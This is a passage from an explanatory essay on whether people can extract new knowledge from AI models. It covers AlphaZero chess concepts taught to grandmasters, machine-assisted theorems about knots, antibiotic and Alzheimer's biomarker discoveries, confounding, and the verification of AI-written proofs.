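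Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (roughly, how far chance might have moved the average) of 0.12. The average is right, since the players gained 11 puzzles on 13 concepts, but the standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. With those results, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, however the gains were distributed. The average would then be less than three times its standard error, instead of seven times, which still suggests a real improvement but with much less certainty. The researchers may have calculated the figure in some other way, and they say that so small a study should count only as a proof of concept.

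### A concept that one player learned

Players name the squares of a chessboard by a letter for the column and a number for the row. In one puzzle, on White's ninth move, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural choice that brings a piece into play and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5. If Black attacks it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. This leads to the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

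The difference matters a few moves later. Black moves the king to the side of the board behind that pawn, the players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves a knight so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen. White takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a piece worth nine points for two pieces worth six in total. But the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and White stands better. White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

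In a second puzzle from the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares several advances. In one line, White eventually offers the pawn beside its own king, which opens the position to White's advantage. Players usually avoid this because it gives away a pawn and exposes the king.

The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase, but solved two of the four new ones after studying AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term purposes, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They concede that what the two positions have in common is not immediately clear. They also measured how the vector related to vectors for human concepts, and found links to gaining space for White and to recapturing pieces. These links fit the puzzles,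 but a player could not use them to work out what to do in either one.

The bishop move surprised the grandmaster because it combined two ideas that strong players already know, provoking a pawn into advancing and sacrificing the queen. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts they found often combine known ideas in ways that break with the usual principles. They speculate that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, the grandmasters were mostly learning new ways to use and weigh ideas they already had. This would still count as M−H, which in this study includes new reasoning as well as new facts.

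### A concept that another player did not learn

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* also describes a concept that a grandmaster failed to learn. The player solved a puzzle in which White had to advance a pawn to g4 on move 33, but missed one that required advancing a pawn to a4 on move 18. The pawns are on opposite sides of the board, and the moves come at different stages of the game. AlphaZero's vector groups the two positions together, but a player who saw only the positions and the lines might not have realized that one was supposed to help with the other.

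This is also why a single correct answer is weak evidence that someone has learned a concept. A grandmaster might find the advance to g4 through ordinary skill. A player who had grasped an idea that both positions share should do better across the whole set of puzzles. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, it is often impossible to tell whether a player partly understood the concept or just faced a mix of easy and hard positions.

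### What else could explain the improvement

The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. After a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was often wrong, a player might search longer for an alternative without understanding any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that grandmasters routinely look for non-obvious moves and are harder to influence in this way than weaker players. This is plausible, but the same players had just solved only a quarter of the puzzles, so they evidently had not looked hard enough for these particular moves.

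A control group of grandmasters would have helped show whether the concept vectors contributed to the improvement. Some of the student networks trained on random positions as a control, but no grandmasters spent the same time studying AlphaZero's lines from positions unrelated to the concepts. If such a group had improved just as much on the test puzzles, the concept vectors would have contributed nothing.

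World-class players are scarce, so the researchers could instead have tested each grandmaster on some puzzles from another player's concepts. Players who had learned specific ideas should have improved more on the concepts they studied, while those who had only learned to look for surprising moves should have improved on both sets. The researchers could also have included ordinary positions, where the natural move is best, to check whether anyone had started rejecting good moves because they looked too simple.

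The article *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts at all. Its author thinks that people often know an idea and spot it in a position but reject it because they miss an important later move or weigh the idea wrongly against others. For example, a grandmaster knows about moving the bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn to h6, but to see the full value of doing so here, the player has to calculate as far as a queen sacrifice four moves later and judge the resulting position correctly. A simpler reason for the move, also given in the article, is that a pawn on h6 makes Black's pawn advance to f5 less effective. A player could have considered that reason and still preferred to develop the bishop normally.

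Nobody becomes much better at calculating by studying a dozen of AlphaZero's lines, so the players' improvement suggests that poor calculation was not their whole problem. They may have learned which moves deserved more calculation, which is useful and may be what experienced players mean by a feel for a position. But if they could have learned the same thing from any collection of AlphaZero's more surprising moves, the study shows less than it claims.

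Another difficulty is how the puzzles were scored. Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster's answer matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is far stronger than any grandmaster, so matching it is usually a good sign. But chess positions often have more than one good move, and McGrath and colleagues found that networks from separate training runs could strongly favor different replies of about the same quality. A grandmaster might have been marked wrong in the first phase for an excellent move that AlphaZero did not choose, then scored better in the third by learning which moves AlphaZero favors. The researchers reduced this risk by ignoring lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. They could have reduced it further by having another strong program measure how much each of the players' moves weakened their position, as the studies of Go professionals did. They also did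 not test whether the players won more games afterwards, which would have been the most convincing evidence that their chess had improved.

The teaching may also have been too limited to show what people can learn. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and saw only the lines that AlphaZero had calculated. They could not play their own moves against it to see what was wrong with them, as Go players can with an ordinary program. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this, because AlphaZero's best line may never show a player why her own move fails.

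### Later chess research

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment with grandmasters. Outsiders cannot reproduce the extraction exactly because DeepMind does not share AlphaZero's code or games. Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy, but they published the puzzles, so other strong players could try them. Researchers could also apply the method to Leela Chess Zero, a freely available program modelled on AlphaZero that is still among the strongest chess programs.

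Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They tried to detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its activations. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper ones. This result gives some support to Schut and colleagues' choice to search late layers for new concepts, but it does not show that the deeper layers contain new chess knowledge. The network may keep the human concepts there in a form that is harder to detect, or drop them once it has used them to choose a move.

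### Understanding without words

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts without naming them, so they did not have to find words for ideas that no human had thought of. Chess players are used to learning this way, since coaches often set a series of puzzles on one theme. But it makes the result harder to interpret, because a player can follow a plan in one position without having a general idea that applies to others. The players' comments show that they followed and admired many of AlphaZero's plans, and one called an idea useful but "not natural". Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, who finds some explicit understanding in the comments but says it is difficult to judge how complete it was.

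A grandmaster can benefit from a concept without fully understanding it. If studying the puzzles helps her find better moves, she will win more games, even if she can't explain what she has learned. She could also pass the concept on to a student by giving them the same puzzles.

This may not be enough in other fields. Been Kim, a DeepMind researcher who worked on the study, acknowledges that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru, which also summarises the extract. She reportedly adds that a scientist would hardly be satisfied with solving problems without being able to explain the method to colleagues.

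## Extracting scientific knowledge from models trained on data

Researchers who want to extract knowledge from a model in a form that other scientists can check generally follow four steps:

1. Train a model to predict something that experts predict less well or cannot predict at all.
2. Find out which inputs or internal features its predictions depend on.
3. Turn the finding into a hypothesis in the field's own terms.
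4. Test the hypothesis without the model.

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, illustrate the idea with flat-sided solids such as cubes and pyramids. Suppose a researcher trains a model to predict how many faces a solid has from its corners, edges, volume and surface area. If the model does well on new solids, there is probably a pattern to find. She then notices that changing the volume or surface area makes no difference to the predictions, so she concentrates on the corners and edges and eventually arrives at Euler's formula:

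faces = edges − corners + 2

A cube has 12 edges and 8 corners, so Euler's formula gives 6 faces. Someone who has proved the formula no longer needs the model.

A model may do no better than chance even when the data contain a pattern, because the pattern may be too complicated for it to learn. When a model does succeed, even a faithful explanation of it describes only the model. Researchers who read the rules of a pneumonia model in the 1990s correctly saw that it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. Researchers therefore need to test a hypothesis drawn from a model separately. They should also check whether ordinary statistics on the same data would have led them to the same hypothesis, in which case they didn't need to interpret a neural network.

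### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends joined. Mathematicians compare knots using invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends, as long as it isn't cut. Some are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others, such as volume, come from hyperbolic geometry, a geometry of curved space that fits the space around most knots. Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and this geometry.

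Davies and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, suspected that there was one. They trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. On knots it had not seen, the network was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never wrong by more than 2. The team then gave each input a score:

r = the average of |∂L/∂x| over all the knots

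Here x is the input and L measures the network's prediction error, so r shows how much the error changes when x changes slightly. Many saliency maps use the same calculation, but r averages it over a whole dataset. Three inputs scored much higher than the rest, and a new network given only those three did just as well.

The three inputs describe a tube-shaped surface around the knot. Cut open and laid flat, the surface is a parallelogram. One side, λ, corresponds to travelling once along the string, and the other, μ, to travelling once around it. μ is a complex number, so it counts as two inputs, a horizontal part and a vertical part. The mathematicians combined all three into a new quantity, the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle:

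slope = λ × (horizontal part of μ) ÷ (length of μ)²

For one knot with 12 crossings, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, so the slope is 27.72 × (−1.28) ÷ 1.91, or about −18.6. The knot's signature is −8, and twice that, −16, is fairly close to the slope. Other knots roughly follow the same pattern. A linear model using only the slope predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time, as often as the network did, so the slope seems to capture everything the network had learned about the relationship.

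The team first conjectured that twice the signature and the slope never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant. Several large datasets supported this, one of them with about 1.7 million knots. But the mathematicians then generated about 36,000 knots of a special kind to try to break the conjecture, and some of them did. They revised it and proved the new version:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

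Here c is a constant, and the injectivity radius is another geometric measurement, which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof, which constructs a surface whose edge is the knot and uses an earlier theorem to calculate the signature from that surface. The proof does not depend on the network. The mathematicians wrote it themselves, so people understood it from the start, unlike some machine-written proofs.

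The theorem is new knowledge. According to *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024), it surprised some topologists because the two kinds of invariant had seemed so different. The network's share of the credit is less clear. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that machine learning showed only that a relationship existed and that three inputs accounted for most of it. People chose the dozen or so candidate inputs, invented the slope, looked for counterexamples and proved the theorem.

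Ernest Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough. Neural networks have the greatest advantage on data such as images, where there are thousands of inputs and no small group of them determines the answer. This problem had about 12 inputs and nearly three million examples. Later work supports him. *KAN* (2024), which introduces a different neural network design, reports better accuracy on the same problem with about 200 adjustable numbers instead of 300,000. It also mentions an unpublished result from Georgia Tech, where a conventional network with only 60 reached 80% accuracy. But these researchers already knew there was something to find, so their success doesn't show that a statistician would have found it first.

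The most important part of μ also differed between the two designs. The original analysis ranked the vertical part first, according to *KAN*, while the newer network relied mainly on the horizontal part. Both parts appear in the formula for the slope, so either result would have pointed the mathematicians to μ. If they had studied only the top-scoring input, the choice of network could have affected what they found.

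Ernest Davis adds that the work became famous because it involved AI, which gave everyone on the team, including the mathematicians, a reason to exaggerate the AI's part. This is a reason to be cautious about the team's account of the discovery, but not about the theorem, since any mathematician can check the proof.

The network seems to have contributed more to another discovery that Davies and colleagues describe. A permutation is an ordering of a list, and mathematicians associate certain pairs of permutations with a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. For 40 years they have conjectured that this polynomial can be calculated from a graph of the permutations that lie between the two, in which two permutations are linked if they differ by a swap. The graphs can have up to 362,880 points, far too many for a person to search for patterns.

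The team trained a network to predict the polynomials from the graphs, then looked at which parts of each graph most affected its predictions. Swaps involving the first or last item appeared in those parts more often than expected, even though the network's input didn't include which swap each link represented. The pattern remained when the team retrained the network ten times. The mathematicians had not expected it, and it led them to a way of splitting each graph into two simpler parts and a proof that the polynomial can be calculated from them.

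The proof shows that one particular split always works. If every split of this kind works, the 40-year-old conjecture is true for these permutations. The team checked about three million graphs by computer and found no exception. Ernest Davis accepts that his objection about conventional statistics does not apply here. But he notes that the team had to design the network around what mathematicians already knew about calculating these polynomials, and that the network worked much better once the team had chosen a suitable part of the graph to give it.

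### Antibiotics that share a substructure

The bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* causes abscesses and blood poisoning, and some strains resist most common antibiotics. *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) describes a search for new drugs against it. The team tested 39,312 compounds to see which stopped the bacteria growing and which killed three types of human cell. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms linked by bonds, and then used the networks to predict the effects of about 12 million other compounds. They kept the 3,646 with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, an unfamiliar structure and suitable chemical properties.

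To find out why these compounds scored well, the team used a search similar to AlphaGo's that repeatedly removes atoms and bonds from a molecule and uses the network to score what is left. For example, if a 30-atom molecule scores 0.9 and a 12-atom piece of it scores 0.8 by itself, the piece accounts for most of the prediction, and the team calls it a rationale. If several promising molecules share a rationale, a chemist can propose that they form a class of antibiotics and that the shared piece makes them work.

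The team calculated rationales for 380 compounds, tested them in the laboratory, and then focused on two that shared a promising rationale. Both worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including the hospital infection MRSA, and one of them reduced MRSA in two kinds of infection in mice. Further experiments showed that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterium's membrane. This last finding could not have come from the networks, because they were trained only on structures and test results, with no information about how any compound worked.

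The class is new, partly because the team looked for unfamiliar structures. Nobody knows yet whether it will produce a usable medicine. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, say that about 90% of candidates in traditional drug development fail before or during the first phase of human trials.

The people who developed the method also ran the tests, and they have business interests in the field. GEN's *Drug Discovery Using Deep Learning* describes Wong as a co-founder of Integrated Biosciences and Collins as the founding chair of its scientific advisory board. But other laboratories can make the compounds and see whether the bacteria stop growing, without having to trust the networks or the rationales.

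It is less certain that the networks contained knowledge that chemists lacked. Lynn Silver, an antibiotics consultant whose opinion appears alongside Wong and Collins's account, thinks the system may well improve on random screening, which is a much lower standard than an expert chemist. No chemist could assess 12 million molecules one at a time, so the networks' main advantage may be speed, which would make them more like a pocket calculator than AlphaZero.

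A simpler approach would have been to count which substructures were more common among the active compounds in the original tests. If 5% of the compounds with a certain ring stopped the bacteria growing, compared with 1% of those without it, the ring would be worth investigating. This works only for substructures that appear in enough of the tested compounds. Chemists could also have looked for a substructure shared by many of the compounds the networks scored highest, but molecules often share substructures that have no effect. The search for rationales is meant to avoid this by finding the substructure that raises the score. To measure how much the search helps, researchers would have to test equal numbers of compounds chosen with and without it and compare how many new classes each group produced.

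### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

When cells die, they release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to neuroscience, trained a model called Pleiades on these fragments and other human DNA. According to GEN, the model has 7 billion parameters, and its training data included methylation, the pattern of chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades's activations. The blood samples came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, and clinicians had diagnosed about half of them with the disease.

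Prima Mente is a customer of Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and used them to study the model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the model's accuracy as comparable to that of the leading protein-based tests. The model was scored against clinicians' own diagnoses of those 81 people, so it could match the clinicians but not outperform them. But clinicians can't recognise Alzheimer's from millions of DNA fragments, so there was still something to learn from how the model did it.

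Goodfire's researchers first used probes, like those that found human concepts in AlphaZero, on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes recovered each fragment's methylation and length accurately, and the part of the genome it came from less well. They showed what information was available to the classifier, but not which of it the classifier used. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and calculated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

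This suggested that people with Alzheimer's have different fragment lengths, a hypothesis that the researchers could test without Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics about length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They resampled the data from the 81 people 100 times, kept the 11 measurements that proved useful in at least 90 of the samples, and combined them in a simple formula called a logistic regression. They then tested this formula, and others based on different measurements, on 25 people from a separate group of patients and volunteers.

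Each formula's score was its AUROC, the probability that the formula ranks a randomly chosen person with the disease above a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect formula scores 1.

| Measurements in the formula | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
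| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The result for fragment length is probably better than chance, but the intervals are too wide to show that length is more useful than methylation. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one person with the disease and one without. Each person with the disease would be in 13 of those pairs, so one unusual patient could change the AUROC by as much as 0.08.

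The combined formula did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (an AUROC of 0.51). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, which is possible, but the formula would also have failed on Parkinson's patients if it reflected something about how the Alzheimer's studies collected their samples.

Much of the biology was already familiar. Cancer researchers use fragment lengths to look for tumours. A common length, 167 base pairs, is about the amount of DNA that wraps around one of the protein spools that package it, plus a short connecting piece. Pleiades's activations differed between fragments of about this length and others, so the model had learned a pattern that researchers already knew. The new claim is that fragment lengths can help to detect Alzheimer's. Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, which promotes the company's work in biology, calls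 this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, meaning a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The company's longer account more cautiously calls the work an early proof of concept and says that length may predict the disease only because it is correlated with something else. The cautious description is better because the test included only 25 people.

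Goodfire analysed the model and tested the formula, using data from its customer. Both companies benefit if the finding is correct, so a successful replication by researchers with no stake in it would be much stronger evidence. Studies of larger groups were under way when Goodfire published its account.

The interpretability work saved some searching, but ordinary statistics could have found the same result. A statistician could have calculated the same 2,478 measurements and fitted the same formula without using Pleiades, and the research on cancer was a good reason to try. Goodfire's analysis gave researchers a reason to try fragment length before the many other possibilities. That could be valuable to Prima Mente, which, Goodfire says, had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could test particular ones in the laboratory and seek approval from the American drug regulator.

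### Features of genome and protein models

Biologists also train models on the DNA of many species or on the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. A genome model can learn by predicting the next letter in a stretch of DNA, so it picks up regularities that help it predict, without anyone labeling the genes. Researchers can then train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and compare where each feature is strong with maps of known genes and other structures.

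A prominent example is Evo 2, a model of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers and researchers from Goodfire found features in the model that match known structures, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. These rediscoveries, like the concept of king safety that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero, help show that the method works, but much simpler programs could find the same boundaries.

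New knowledge is more likely to come from cases where a model's feature disagrees with existing records. Suppose a feature of a protein model is strong at 500 sites, and a database lists 480 of them as zinc-binding sites. The other 20 might be binding sites that nobody has recorded. But the model might also be wrong about them, or the feature might represent a shape that only usually occurs with zinc binding. A biologist could find out by making the proteins and measuring whether they bind zinc. She should first use ordinary software to compare the 20 sequences with known binding sites, because it might identify most of them without the model.

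The same distinction applies to predictions about genetic variants, which are differences in DNA between people. Goodfire claims state-of-the-art accuracy at predicting which variants cause disease, based on 839,000 variants in ClinVar, a public database where laboratories record their assessments. It has also published predictions with explanations for all 4.2 million variants in the database. A prediction that agrees with a laboratory's assessment repeats what people already believed. Laboratories may use computer predictions as part of their evidence, so the agreement isn't entirely independent.

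A prediction about a variant that nobody has managed to classify could be new knowledge, but someone would have to confirm it, for example by checking whether the variant and the disease occur together in families. An obvious, simple comparison is with the same position in other species' DNA, because evolution tends to preserve the letters that matter. Biologists would learn more from an explanation of the prediction if it also included what the variant disrupts, such as the place where a protein attaches to the DNA, because they could then test that directly.

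Orgad and colleagues list several proposals for using interpretability to check scientific models and class them as concrete but not yet validated. They put the work on AlphaZero's chess concepts in a higher category because its researchers tested the concepts on people.

### When a model has learned about the dataset

The main danger in extracting knowledge from a model is confounding. A confounder is a variable that correlates with the outcome in the data but is not part of what the researchers want to understand. A model can use a confounder to make accurate predictions, and a correct explanation of the model will then mislead anyone who takes it as an explanation of the world.

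Neural networks can learn to identify which hospital took a chest X-ray, because hospitals use different machines, position patients differently and put different markers on the images. Suppose researchers train a network to detect pneumonia on 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. The first hospital treats many severely ill patients, and 400 of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 20 at the second. The network could ignore the lungs and give every X-ray from the first hospital a higher pneumonia score.

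If someone picks one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, there is a 59% chance that the first comes from the hospital with more pneumonia and the second from the other hospital, in which case the network ranks them correctly. There is a 39% chance that both come from the same hospital and tie. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking, the network has an AUROC of about 0.79. Within either hospital, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would give every patient the same score.

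As with the pneumonia model, testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, but a saliency map might reveal it by highlighting a marker in the corner of the image.

Neural networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, although radiologists cannot, and no single obvious feature of the images seems to account for it. Suppose the patients of one race in a dataset have more recorded heart disease because their hospital refers them for X-rays only when they are very ill. A network could then use signs of race to predict heart disease. Researchers who examined it might find a concept vector that strongly affected the prediction and matched nothing in the textbooks. They could easily announce it as a new early sign of heart disease, when it predicted the disease only because of how one hospital refers its patients.

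Confounders are therefore especially troublesome for anyone looking for knowledge that machines have and humans lack (M−H). The researchers could compare patients of the same race, but only if they thought of race as a possible confounder, and the next confounder might be something nobody recorded.

Testing a finding without the model protects against confounding only if the test also breaks the link with the confounder. Wong and Collins's team could add a compound to some dishes of bacteria and leave similar dishes untreated, so how they chose the compounds could not explain why the bacteria stopped growing. The proof about knots covers every hyperbolic knot, including kinds that were not in the network's training data. Goodfire, however, could only compare people who already had Alzheimer's with people who did not, which does not break the link.

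Testing the formula on a separate group guarded against quirks of the first study unless the second study shared them, which it could well have done. For example, if a blood sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. If both studies had tended to process patients' samples later than volunteers' samples, fragment length would have distinguished patients from volunteers even if the disease had no effect on it. Researchers could rule this out by taking blood from patients and volunteers at the same clinics, and having staff who don't know the diagnoses process the samples in random order after the same delay.

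## Correct results that no one understands

The mathematicians who proved the theorem about knots understood it because they wrote the proof themselves. Mathematicians have lacked that kind of understanding for some theorems since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours.

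To prove that four colours are enough for any map, Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five and considered the smallest of them. If this map had a country with only three neighbours, they could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that none of its neighbours had. The map would then need only four colours, so the smallest map that needs five can't contain such a country. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours confirming that none of them could occur in it, which means that no map needs five colours.

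*One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine* (Strogatz, 2018) treats the four-colour theorem as an early case of a machine giving people an answer without insight. Other mathematicians later cut the number of arrangements to check to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the whole proof with a proof-checking program, which removed any serious doubt that the theorem was true. But someone who asks why four colours are enough will still hear that hundreds of cases happen to work out.

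### What a formal check settles

Formal verification means checking a proof mechanically. Lean, the program that most recent AI work uses, reads proofs written in a formal language. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, an author would write the numbers as 2k and 2m, and offer k + m as the number whose double is their sum. The author would then have to derive 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) from the rules of arithmetic. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

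A proof checked by Lean is a better reason for trust than any track record. A system with a perfect record may still fail on the next case, but a valid proof about all maps covers every map. The reliability of the proof's author also hardly matters. An AI that could prove only one statement in ten would still be useful, because Lean would reject the nine failed attempts.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that number system has no negative numbers. Lean would therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers, and a reader who took the minus sign in the usual sense would believe something false. Checking a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it takes a person who knows the subject.

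In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from a lack of understanding and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought mathematicians make progress when they help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do that. He had learned this partly from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but explained little of the thinking behind them. Other mathematicians soon left the field, although many good problems remained. When he moved to another area, he put more effort into explaining how he thought, and more people joined him.

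### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of mathematical results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. If each group has one main result, Lean had checked roughly 156 of them, and the other 216 or so had only a written argument. According to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI published about half the results without full verification.

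The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two needed. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but the share with errors could be much higher, since hardly anyone had read the rest.

Readers struggled even with results that Lean had checked. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large sets of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, where the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The conjecture states that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is NP-hard. A fast method for finding them would therefore also solve a huge range of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If the conjecture is true and no such method exists, computers can't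 quickly find even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems.

Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, started reading the proof the night it was released. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions on his blog. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages in which she called the paper impossible to read without help from AI. She wrote that it relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around results that seemed to rule out that approach, and that many of its citations were irrelevant. To find out what the paper claimed about its central construction, she had to ask OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to combine statements from all over the text.

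Moshkovitz then spent most of several weeks studying the proof with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of October she could describe its main innovation, a new code, which is a redundant way of writing down an answer so that a few random checks will expose a bad one. In early November she gave a three-hour public lecture on the proof. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that she explained where attempts using two older codes had got stuck and how the new one avoids their limitations. She didn't get to the part of the proof showing that bad answers fail the checks. Other experts were still working on fuller accounts.

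Moshkovitz had a Lean formalization from the first day, so she spent her weeks of work mainly trying to understand the proof. When a result has no formalization, readers have to judge the argument themselves, and bad writing makes that harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. The writer also asked an older OpenAI model about the release, and it labelled at least one of the major results a serious hallucination. That answer is weak evidence about whether the result is true, because a weaker model may mistake an unfamiliar argument for a wrong one, just as commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake.

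In September OpenAI had also claimed a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a moving fluid always have well-behaved solutions. The AI's answer describes a flow that breaks down after a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the solution took 88 hours to develop and 17 hours to formalise and verify, but calls it a proposed solution. Outside experts need to confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem.

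Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, have accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. A formal check can't settle that dispute because it doesn't show where a proof's ideas came from.

### A machine proof that people digested

On 6 November Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. The conjecture concerns quantum algorithms that answer yes or no after making a limited number of queries to their input, a string of bits. If an algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in those bits. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in this polynomial when the bit flips. The conjecture is that if a polynomial of low degree always lies between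 0 and 1 and varies a fair amount, at least one bit has a fair amount of influence.

An ordinary computer could then imitate the quantum algorithm on most inputs. It would read the most influential bit, work out which remaining bit was now the most influential, and continue until the unread bits hardly mattered. Large quantum speedups on yes-or-no problems of this kind must therefore depend on some special structure in the input.

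The proof in Turturean (2026), *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, gives this bound, where d is the degree:

largest influence ≥ (variance ÷ d)⁷

David Turturean ran several instances of an unreleased Anthropic model in a research system that he had developed at the company. The instances wrote their first complete proof, with an exponent of 22, on the third day. They later reduced the exponent to 11 and then to 7, and Lean accepted all three versions. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean rechecked the four final theorems. According to the company's documentation, human readers must confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, and one theorem relies on other researchers' work that nobody has formalised.

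Two days after the announcement, Aaronson wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it was correct because Lean had checked it and other experts had gone over it. Henry Yuen had reacted similarly in August to a proof that settled one of his favourite open problems. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the proof is correct and mentions that it reportedly has a Lean formalization. Both had good reasons to trust the proofs, but they couldn't learn from those reasons why the theorems were true.

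Four of the experts Aaronson relied on wrote a guide to the proof, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). The guide divides the proof into four main steps and relates each to earlier research. They used Anthropic's public models in the process and accepted a weaker bound to make the main ideas easier to see.

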